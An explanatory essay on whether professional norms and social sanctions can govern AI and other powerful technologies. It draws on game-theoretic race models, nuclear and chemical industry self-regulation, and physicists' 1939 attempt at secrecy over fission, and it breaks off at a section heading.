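# Can social and professional norms govern technologies that promise great power?

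## The question and the main argument on each side

People who work with a dangerous technology sometimes restrain it without waiting for a law. Scientists have withheld papers and postponed experiments, companies have promised not to build certain products, and campaigners have made some weapons shameful to own. This restraint relies on expectation and disapproval rather than police or courts. How well it works depends a lot on what people could gain by ignoring it. That makes artificial intelligence (AI) a hard case, because many of the officials and executives closest to it believe that whoever gets ahead will gain great wealth, military strength or political power.

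A *norm* is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and enforce through approval and disapproval. People in a queue, for example, expect one another to wait their turn and glare at anyone who pushes in. A *professional norm* belongs to an occupation or a research field, which enforces it mainly through careers, publication and reputation. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) mentions an example from AI, in which NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, began to require authors to submit a statement on the wider impact of their work.

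A *social sanction* is a penalty that involves no state force, such as the loss of standing, colleagues, recruits, customers or funding. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck wanted his profession to impose heavier sanctions on members who worked for the military. He complained that they kept their positions in scientific societies and stayed on friendly terms even with colleagues who objected to military work.

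The dispute is over whether subnational governance can survive when a technology offers a large power reward. *Subnational governance* means rules that professions, firms and civil society make and enforce. For example, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a private group, proposes to screen orders for synthetic DNA to catch customers who might misuse it. A *state-led regime* means rules that governments make and enforce, through national laws such as the European Union's AI Act or treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A *power reward* is the military, political or economic advantage that goes to whoever develops or uses a technology first or best.

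### Why a large reward may defeat a norm

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that norms cannot govern technologies that promise great power, at least on their own. They sort the ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules (professions and firms, states, or international bodies) and by when the rules apply (during development, as the technology spreads, or once it is in use). They ask how well each would govern "transformative AI", their name for AI that could rapidly and irreversibly change some part of society or the economy.

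Emery-Xu and colleagues start with the strengths of norms. AI is complicated, and the people who build it usually understand its risks first. AI also develops faster than a government department can write rules. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has since made the same complaint about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. Professions can also act where states have not. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote the DNA-screening group's figure that 94% of countries have no national oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

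However, a profession may well act faster than a parliament and still be too late. Near the end of the paper, the same three researchers remark that AI's pace leaves norms little time to evolve.

They then give two conditions for norms to work. First, the people in a field have to agree on what the rules are for, because a sanction needs most of the field to take part. A researcher shunned by half the profession can work with the other half. Second, the threat of a sanction must not be "overshadowed by other imperatives", such as the desire for security or profit. Professional punishments only deter people who want professional rewards. Someone who cares more about making a fortune or serving a government loses little when colleagues shun them, and someone who works outside the field's circles may not notice.

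They think AI is likely to fail the condition about motives. If a technology would shift the balance of power between states, or make the firm that first invents it very rich, social sanctions will be too weak to govern it. They give two reasons to expect this of AI. Nearly all current AI rests on deep learning, a single family of methods for training software on large amounts of data, so a commercial advance can quickly become a military one. And if AI automates large parts of an economy, the state that hosts it can turn the extra growth into power. The reasoning resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating, no matter what the other does.

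Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect scientists and engineers to side with their compatriots in a time of international tension, whatever the norms of their field. These professions cross borders, but their members are also citizens. The paper's example is the summer of 1914. The workers' movement had hoped that its members would refuse to fight one another for their countries. On May Day, workers in Vienna marched for peace, bread and freedom. Many of the same people marched again on 1 August, chanting that all Serbs must die. The Second International, the federation of Europe's socialist parties, broke up that year over national interests. The paper cites the military historian Michael Howard, who rejects the idea that elites had manipulated the crowds and argues that nationalism simply appealed to people more.

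The example is only suggestive evidence about professions. A mass movement on the eve of a war had few ways to punish a member who joined up, whereas a research field can refuse to publish someone's work or hire them. Because countries were mobilising in 1914, the example supports the claim that solidarity across borders gives way once war comes. It is weaker evidence about a long commercial and military rivalry in peacetime, which is what AI researchers work in.

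The paper's conclusion is more modest than its argument might suggest. The three researchers think subnational governance can influence how fast AI spreads and in what direction it develops "at the margin". They even expect social sanctions to become stronger than they used to be, because professions are now better connected. They think norms will very likely fail in some aspects of governing transformative AI, which is a weaker claim than that norms do nothing.

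### Valuable technologies that people left alone

One reply to this argument is that a large reward doesn't always outweigh disapproval. A very valuable technology that people declined to pursue would be evidence for this. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, looked for such cases. Jeffrey Heninger did the case studies, and Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from them in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

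The most striking example is geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, a ratio of about a thousand to one. Nobody has done it. Climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented even research, including small experiments. Their case is partly circular, because they object that nobody has shown the technique to be safe while blocking the work that might show it. The taboo depended on a few people. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

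The restraint on nuclear power came mostly from the state. Italy banned it. In the United States, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build, by Korzekwa's figures, and he estimates that some countries have forgone tens of billions of dollars a year, and lost thousands of lives, by building so few. Builders of a new technology usually learn to make it more cheaply as they make more of it. From about 1970 the shortage of new reactors slowed that learning, which made nuclear power less competitive and further discouraged construction.

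The remaining case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. But the first challenge trial of a covid vaccine came only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. The norms of medical ethics discouraged challenge trials, and the review boards that must approve research on human subjects enforced those norms.

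From these cases Korzekwa concludes that social norms can strongly deter people, especially when there is also enforceable regulation. Regulation defines what is forbidden, and the norm makes doing it unthinkable. He guesses that if the drug company Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of both the regulator and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived, and that a fine would have mattered far less. Regulators have their own reasons for caution, because the public blames them for approvals that go wrong and gives them little credit for those that go well.

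Korzekwa says that he did not research most of these numbers carefully and that he wrote with more confidence than he feels. His most serious doubt is about who could have profited, and he cannot tell whether the temptation in these cases was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which electricity companies cannot sell. An earlier vaccine would have saved many people, but demand was not changing quickly, so Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little extra from the head start. Still, some of the gain was private. Switching from coal to nuclear power could save tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States, and drug companies spend billions a year on trials.

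This caveat greatly weakens the study as evidence against Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose claim concerns the reward to the individual actor that breaks the norm. A technology worth a trillion dollars to the world but little to any one company or country does not test that claim. The three cases also offered no prize for coming first. A country that builds its reactors ten years after its neighbour gets the same electricity from them, and a country that waits to cool the planet gives up little for now, because warming is not yet doing very much harm. Where restraint was firmest, the law was responsible for much of it. The study does show that disapproval can hold back something of great value to society for decades, and that it can be written into rules that remain effective even when an actor would gain by breaking them.

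Korzekwa himself doubts that the result carries over neatly to AI. Climate scientists kept geoengineering from growing while the field was young, but thousands of people have already built careers in AI. A half-built reactor is easy to recognise, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. A single powerful AI system could endanger everybody, whereas the risk from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a norm that stopped most AI developers might not be enough. He also expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would give developers a real temptation to break the norm.

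### The reward that firms and states see in AI

The other way to argue against Emery-Xu and colleagues is to deny that the reward from AI is as large as they fear. In late 2026, few of the people in charge of AI seemed to hold that view.

Firms' hopes and worries both concern AI that helps build better AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of itself. By November, the possibility of a runaway loop had reached the American military trade press, in Croxton's (2026) *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Such a loop would change the value of a lead. In most industries, a rival catches up within a few months or years. But if the leading model speeds up work on its successor, a small lead can widen, and customers who switch to the better product pay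 for the next round of development. Emery-Xu and colleagues had described this possibility in 2024, when competitors could still copy most advances within months.

Amodei argues for restraint in his essay and grants that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom". But he supports a coordinated slowdown partly because companies could join it without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead, so even he treats the rewards of power as something his plan must protect.

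In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people in every field. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton had already called the subject a national security issue and rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on while the United States backed away. The American lead may be small. VOV's *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an analysis from Vietnam's state broadcaster, cites a Stanford survey that put the best American model only about 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival in March 2026.

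Emery-Xu and colleagues list espionage among the pressures that a norm cannot withstand, because a developer who holds back gains little safety if a rival can catch up by stealing its work. Clayton called both commercial and state-sponsored spying "realities" of the AI race, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He spoke soon after the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in a company conference room, though he did not say that any state was behind it.

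The wish to shape norms can become a reason to race. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. By that reasoning, a company that cares about good norms should try to get ahead and settle the standards afterwards.

Sceptics question whether AI will bring the power it promises. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also decide what a country can do, and he thinks people who warn about a race assert its stakes more than they demonstrate them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal agrees that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but says it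 is not certain to arrive.

Doubters like Bauschard may be right about how much power the technology would bring, but the strength of a norm depends mostly on what people believe. A government that expects the first superintelligence to determine the course of the next century will put up with a good deal of disapproval, even if that expectation later proves mistaken. Such doubts would help a norm hold only if they persuaded the people tempted to break it.

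### Three questions for the historical record

Both sides can cite historical cases, but they often talk past each other because a norm can succeed in one respect and fail in another. It helps to ask three separate questions about each case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues say that norms change behaviour at the margin. A norm may delay a discovery, steer a researcher to a safer project or make a company add a safeguard, even if it doesn't stop the technology. Delay is valuable if somebody uses the time well. These effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe what people would have done without the norm.

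Emery-Xu and colleagues say that norms do not stop a determined actor, one that badly wants the reward and can withstand the social consequences. The AI Impacts cases don't settle the question, because their actors may not have been very determined. A fair test needs an actor who could have made a large gain and knew it. It also has to rule out more ordinary explanations for restraint, such as the actor already having another weapon that did the same job.

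A norm that fails to hold by itself may still give lawmakers something to build on, such as definitions, inspection methods, a body of experts or a public that expects rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected international AI governance to develop unevenly, with some commitments eventually passing into binding law and others remaining voluntary. Emery-Xu and colleagues also see a role for norms after laws are in place. They suspect that norms, though too weak to limit transformative AI in its early days, could "stabilize, entrench, and refine" whatever regime emerges over the following decades.

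A government may also point to voluntary promises as a reason to leave the law alone. In autumn 2026, the Trump administration was pressing AI companies to adopt voluntary safeguards such as internal controls and external reviews. At the same time, according to Asianet Newsable, Clayton maintained that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with the harms.

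## How social sanctions work on actors with much to gain

A social sanction deters someone if they expect to lose more from it than they would gain by breaking the norm. Let *G* be the gain from *defection*, which means breaking a shared restraint while others keep to it. Let *p* be the chance that others impose a sanction, and *L* the loss it would cause. The actor complies when

*p* × *L* > *G*

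Suppose colleagues have a 50% chance of noticing a forbidden experiment, and would then deprive the researcher of standing worth 10 units to her. Her expected loss is 5. That deters her if the experiment would bring her 4 units, but not if it would bring her 6. (The numbers here and in the games below are illustrations, not estimates.)

A profession can raise *p* by watching its members more closely, but never above 1, and it cannot take away more than a member gets from belonging. If *G* is larger than what the member gets from belonging, even perfect enforcement fails. Emery-Xu and colleagues mean this when they say that other imperatives can overshadow a sanction. A court can go further by imprisoning people or confiscating the gain itself.

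A large prize may also weaken the sanction. If a company breaks the norm and gets far ahead, some of its former critics will want to work for it or invest in it, so the sanction fades once the company has succeeded. But some people share the norm's aim and would think less of themselves for breaking it. Losing self-respect doesn't depend on anyone else noticing, so fear of it can restrain even people who work in secret.

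### How disapproval reaches people, firms and states

Scientists are unusually vulnerable to their colleagues' disapproval, because those colleagues also review their papers and decide whether to hire them. AI researchers used to publish most of their papers and code, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, worry about misuse has made them less open over the past few years. However, publication norms mostly limit how far a discovery spreads and do much less to stop the research. They also have little influence on a scientist whose employer pays for results it never meant to publish.

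Social disapproval has to work on a firm through the people it needs. For an AI company, the most important of these may be recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates, and that he sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media.

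The mechanism is plausible, since managers notice when someone they wanted goes to a rival. But Amodei runs the company that comes out well in this account, and outsiders can't easily check what candidates said in private or why a rival changed course. A rival could also respond by offering more money. The pressure probably works best on practices that are easy to copy, because a company that ignores it loses only some of its recruits. Amodei adds that the method works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. So a company that wants to restrain others this way has a reason to keep racing. Existing staff can apply pressure too, as when thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon drone programme.

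Customers can put strong pressure on a company when they bear the risk themselves. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed after the 2010 spill, gave aviation as an example. In the 1950s only 20% of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. Boeing needed people to trust aeroplanes, so it worked closely with the federal regulator on safety. By 1991 the number of flights had grown at least tenfold, yet major accidents had fallen to four or five a year. People who buy an AI coding tool differ from airline passengers because, if the company's next model causes a disaster, most of the victims may be people who never bought anything from it.

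Investors can withhold money from a reckless company, but they also stand to profit if it succeeds. Insurers have a clearer interest in caution because they pay for accidents and get no share of the gains from speed.

Disapproval can also affect a chief executive personally. When a company loses customers, shareholders bear most of the cost, but an executive whose peers think he runs a dangerous plant has to face them at the next meeting.

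States are the hardest actors to influence with social sanctions. Their allies can withdraw cooperation, and a formal treaty raises the political and reputational consequences of cheating. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states are notorious for breaking treaties, a freedom that firms lack. Even a country far behind in technology can fine a company like Google billions of dollars. A state can also protect its own scientists and firms from disapproval by funding them and keeping their work secret.

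### When confidence is enough and when it isn't

In the compliance condition, the gain from defection is fixed, but in a race it depends on what others do. The table gives the payoff to one of two hypothetical AI companies that each choose between restraint and racing.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This company races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

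In the first case, racing alone is worth 3. A company that is sure the other will restrain itself will do the same, because mutual restraint is worth 4. A company that is less sure may race out of fear that the other will. If it thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *q*, it expects 4*q* from restraint and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from racing. Restraint is at least as good when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, or *q* ≥ 2/3.

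Game theorists call this an assurance game. A norm can solve it without punishing anybody, because each company only needs to believe that the other is at least two-thirds likely to hold back. Public promises and shared standards may be enough to convince them.

Now suppose that racing alone yields 5. The expected payoff from racing is then 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is more than 4*q* whatever the probability, so the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that is certain of the other's restraint does better by racing, so confidence doesn't help in a single round. But if a lone racer expected to lose more than 1 unit through social sanctions, its payoff would fall below 4 and the companies would be back in an assurance game.

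Emery-Xu and colleagues draw the same distinction. They think that when the main problem is coordination, norms become very important and professions are well placed to set standards. But they think AI is more likely to resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which somebody may have to add explicit rewards and penalties.

Repetition can rescue restraint without an outside enforcer. Suppose the companies face the same choice round after round, and each will race for ever once the other has raced. A defector gets 5 now and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 every time. Let *d* be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with the current one, which reflects both its patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Restraint holds when

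4/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3. Most businesses care about the future at least that much.

If racing alone yields a bigger prize of 20, the threshold rises to (20 − 4)/(20 − 2), or about 0.89. A company that sees a 15% chance of the contest ending before the next round gives that round a weight of at most 0.85, which is below the threshold, so it defects. The expected social penalty needed to deter it in a single round also rises, from 1 unit to 16.

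Retaliation also requires each side to see what the other did. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish a defection in it, so each side has reason to defect in that round and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development does not meet the conditions for cooperation through repeated play.

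### A prize that ends the game

This assumes that a defector can still suffer later. Suppose that racing alone wins a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later round whatever the other company does. Defection then yields 5 in every round and restraint yields 4, so restraint is never worthwhile, however much a company values the future. A more patient company has even more reason to defect, because it values a permanent lead more.

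The lead doesn't have to be certain to undermine the norm. Let *w* be the chance that a company racing alone gains a permanent lead, and assume that ordinary retaliation follows otherwise. The threshold for *d* becomes 1/(3(1 − *w*)). If *w* is zero, this is 1/3, as before, and if *w* is one half, it is 2/3. Once *w* reaches 2/3, no amount of patience is enough. So a belief that AI will soon build its own successors can undermine a norm even among companies that had trusted one another.

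Having more companies also makes restraint harder. If ten companies each have an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is about 60% (0.95^10). If nine out of ten chemical plants cut their pollution, most of the improvement in air quality remains. A norm for AI has less room for exceptions, given Korzekwa's worry about a single dangerous system and the chance that one defector wins a permanent lead.

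The same arithmetic can make restraint fail in an assurance game. If restraint pays only when all nine other companies also show restraint, and each is 95% likely to do so, the chance that all nine comply is about 63%, still below the 2/3 threshold. Every company may therefore race even though it prefers general restraint and thinks each rival will probably comply. In practice the choices are not independent, because companies watch one another. A visible commitment to restraint, or a defection, by one company may lead others to follow.

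### Models and experiments with AI races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) studied how caution or recklessness might spread through an industry in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They built on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which two teams race to dominate a field of AI. In each round, a team can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. The teams earn a little from the market each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. But a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a setback and lose everything it earned. The teams come from a population of 100, whose members tend to copy whoever does better.

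Suppose a careful team works at speed 1 and a reckless team at speed *s*, and let *r* be the chance of a setback. When the prize is large, two careful teams do better than two reckless ones if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a reckless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, which tempts others to copy it, so caution spreads only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If a reckless team is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. When the risk is between them, the teams would all be better off careful, but more of them become reckless over time.

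Copying a rival's last move, which sustains cooperation in many repeated games, doesn't help here. A careful team that starts racing one round after its rival still finishes second and gets no prize.

In the model, punishment by peers does reduce recklessness. A careful team can slow down a reckless one, but it slows itself down too. Han and colleagues suggest that a real company might do this by reporting misconduct to the media or refusing to collaborate. If the punishment stops the rival completely, caution prevails wherever it is better for the group, even if the punisher also stops. Weaker punishment works over a smaller range of risks. But when the risk is low, strong punishment that slows the punisher only a little suppresses risk-taking that would have left the teams better off. Rewards for careful teams avoid that problem, but they usually reduce recklessness less, and teams that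 accept help without giving any outcompete the helpers.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to a model of an AI race. Before the race, two teams can pledge to take precautions, and the pledge counts only if both make it. A team that breaks the pledge faces punishment from the other team or from an outside institution. A team that never pledged can race without penalty.

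When the risk is intermediate, the most successful teams keep the pledge with any team that also makes it, punish those that break it and race against teams that don't pledge, so a team can't exploit them by refusing to pledge. When the risk is low, teams that openly decline to pledge do best, so the system no longer punishes useful risk-taking. The results are similar whether the partner or an institution punishes cheats.

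These results depend on powerful sanctions. In one of the paper's main examples, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 but slows the punisher only from 1 to 0.7, so the cheat becomes the slower of the two. When punishing slows the punisher more, some teams pledge and then cheat. Few professions could slow a company with its own staff, money and computers by two-thirds.

These models also assume that a setback harms only the team that took the risk. An AI disaster could hurt many other people, so the models may understate how much caution society would want. They use two teams and a short race, although Han and colleagues say that adding more players does not change the qualitative results. They also assume a winner-takes-all prize, but *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that AI development need not work that way. Companies might,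 for example, run joint safety tests or agree in advance to share extraordinary profits.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some evidence from people. In the experiment, 338 participants recruited online played companies in two-player races. A safe move advanced a player by one step. An unsafe move advanced them by 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the player in front won 100 units. A winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with their share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

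Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. People often chose unsafe moves even at the highest level of risk. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the rival in the previous round. If the race was level and the participant had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

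The researchers warn that these patterns are associations and don't establish causation. They fit at least one event in the industry. After ChatGPT's success, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in developing language models, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Players in the experiment had no way to damage a reckless rival's reputation, so it measured the pressure on a norm but didn't test whether a norm could resist it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but its players were language models, which followed more extreme policies than people do.

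### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

Some industries have tried to discipline their own members, and American nuclear power is the strongest example of success. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main book on the subject, Rees describes this self-regulation as surprisingly successful. The title refers to the industry's predicament. According to a document on the website of the federal regulator, the NRC, the utilities recognised that the actions of any one of them affected them all.

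INPO's inspection teams include staff from other operators. INPO gives plants numerical grades and keeps the grades confidential, according to slides by Ellis, a former head of the organization. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives meet several times a year and must attend a meeting about the evaluations. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

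Some members resisted INPO during its first five years. A review by senior executives then gave it more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO can take its complaints to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of leadership or a shutdown. INPO's vice-president says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the executives on its board want it to be demanding.

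Institutions with stronger powers reinforced the peer pressure. A utility's INPO rating affects its insurance premium, and Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He also says that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect made the plants insure one another, so each had a financial stake in the others' safety.

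The NRC could also close a plant. In March 1987 it ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO could press the company's managers, but the order came from the NRC, so the shutdown is weak evidence that peers alone can stop a profitable plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission likewise called self-policing a supplement to government oversight. Its members considered a body like INPO for oil drilling as an addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reports.

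*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island in 1979. The head of the NRC told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive" than the regulator's own. A 1998 MIT modelling study credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These findings don't isolate the effect of peer pressure, because federal regulators oversaw the same plants throughout.

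At least one alarming failure also occurred despite more than twenty years of inspection by peers. In 2001 NRC inspectors wanted to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to look for corrosion. Senior officials held off, partly to protect the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. A few months later workers found a hole the size of a football in the steel of the reactor vessel.

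### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry also organised itself after a disaster. A 1984 leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, and the next year Canadian companies launched Responsible Care, a programme of shared codes for safety and the environment. The American trade association adopted it in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

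King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the American Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), they studied a sample of 1,500 chemical companies and found that, after allowing for plant size and product type, members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Lenox told the newspaper that the programme cost companies little and had no way to enforce its rules.

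King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure on firms to behave like their peers, and that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". Lenox later described three problems with self-regulation. The companies with the most to hide may be the most eager to join, members may relax once they can advertise their membership, and every company can benefit from the industry's better image while leaving others to pay for it. Because joining was voluntary, members' slower progress could partly reflect which companies signed up, so it doesn't prove that membership made any company pollute more.

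The National Commission was more favourable. It noted that the association could expel members, and it cited an analysis that credited the programme's success mainly to peer pressure from executives at leading firms, who urged laggards to follow the codes. Executives may well have urged one another to comply at meetings, but the comparison of emissions suggests that this had little effect. Chemical Processing reports that the programme later began to require outside audits, so the study's findings about the earlier, unaudited programme may not apply to the later one.

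### Why one industry policed itself better

A shared reputation can't explain the difference, because both industries had one. Bhopal hurt the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. But the nuclear operators also had a way to raise *p* and *L*. Inspectors went into every plant, so a poor performer could expect its peers to find out. Its chief executive then had to face them, and its insurer and regulator could add to its losses. A chemical company that joined Responsible Care and changed nothing had much less to fear, at least before the outside audits.

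The gain from defection also differed. A chemical company could save money by polluting while its competitors paid for improvements. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility that neglected safety took few customers from the others. It could also lose money, since INPO estimates that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Operators gained nothing from a rival's accident either. Three Mile Island kept the whole American industry from expanding for more than three decades. In the terms of the games above, careful operation was close to an assurance game, and INPO gave each company good reason to trust that the others would be careful too.

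AI companies share part of that predicament, because a disaster at one could lead to public anger and strict laws that affect them all. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, and a company that slows down may lose both to a rival. An inspection body like INPO could let each company verify that the others are showing restraint, though it would not remove the reward for being first.

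Newcomers are already testing the nuclear norm. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers, according to Camacho. The pilot aimed to have reactors sustaining fission by 4 July. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit to rules written for much larger plants, and another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. A former NRC official told Camacho that these firms want to make money and will question anything that doesn't directly help them do so. Meanwhile the head of the NRC was defending plans for fewer inspections by saying that the industry's own safety culture was very strong.

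## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

American nuclear utilities had inspectors, insurers and a federal regulator to back up their disapproval of a careless member. The physicists who first realised that an atomic bomb might be possible had little more than their opinion of one another and some influence over the journals. They first tried to keep their discoveries from Nazi Germany, and some of them later tried to restrain their own government.

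### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

In late 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more neutrons, those neutrons could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might be used to run a power station or make a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien. They also suspected him of wanting money because he had patented his ideas.

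When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely, and he regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. Szilard was asking his colleagues to adopt a norm of secrecy that conflicted with their professional norm of publishing.

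In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, explaining the danger and saying that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not the need to keep them secret. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and after a long argument Fermi went along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider pact. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.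 Physicists would have less to gain by breaking the pact, since they could keep a result secret and still get the credit for it.

The plan quickly gained support. Two prominent British physicists backed it, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States. The main people who had not joined were the French.

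Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, but he and his collaborators also had practical objections. As far as they knew, the appeal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. They might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. If others published first, Joliot's group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news release also led them to think that the Washington group had already announced the crucial result. On 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish.

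Joliot's reasoning resembles the assurance game described earlier, in which a player holds back only if confident that the others will. But Joliot also thought a bomb was many years away, so he saw less to gain from general restraint than Szilard did. Szilard argued that Columbia could keep withholding its papers as a sanction, and that the French would then have to agree to secrecy, because Columbia could read Joliot's results while he couldn't read Columbia's. Nobody found out whether this would work, because George Pegram, the senior physicist who had the final say at Columbia, decided that secrecy was hopeless and released the papers.

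On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research followed in both countries. Weart thinks Szilard's scheme had come "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because Bohr, Fermi and the French all doubted that manuscripts passing between laboratories in four countries would be kept from the Germans, and physicists elsewhere were already working on the same problem. Joliot's agreement might have gained some time, but probably not much.

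### The secrecy of 1940

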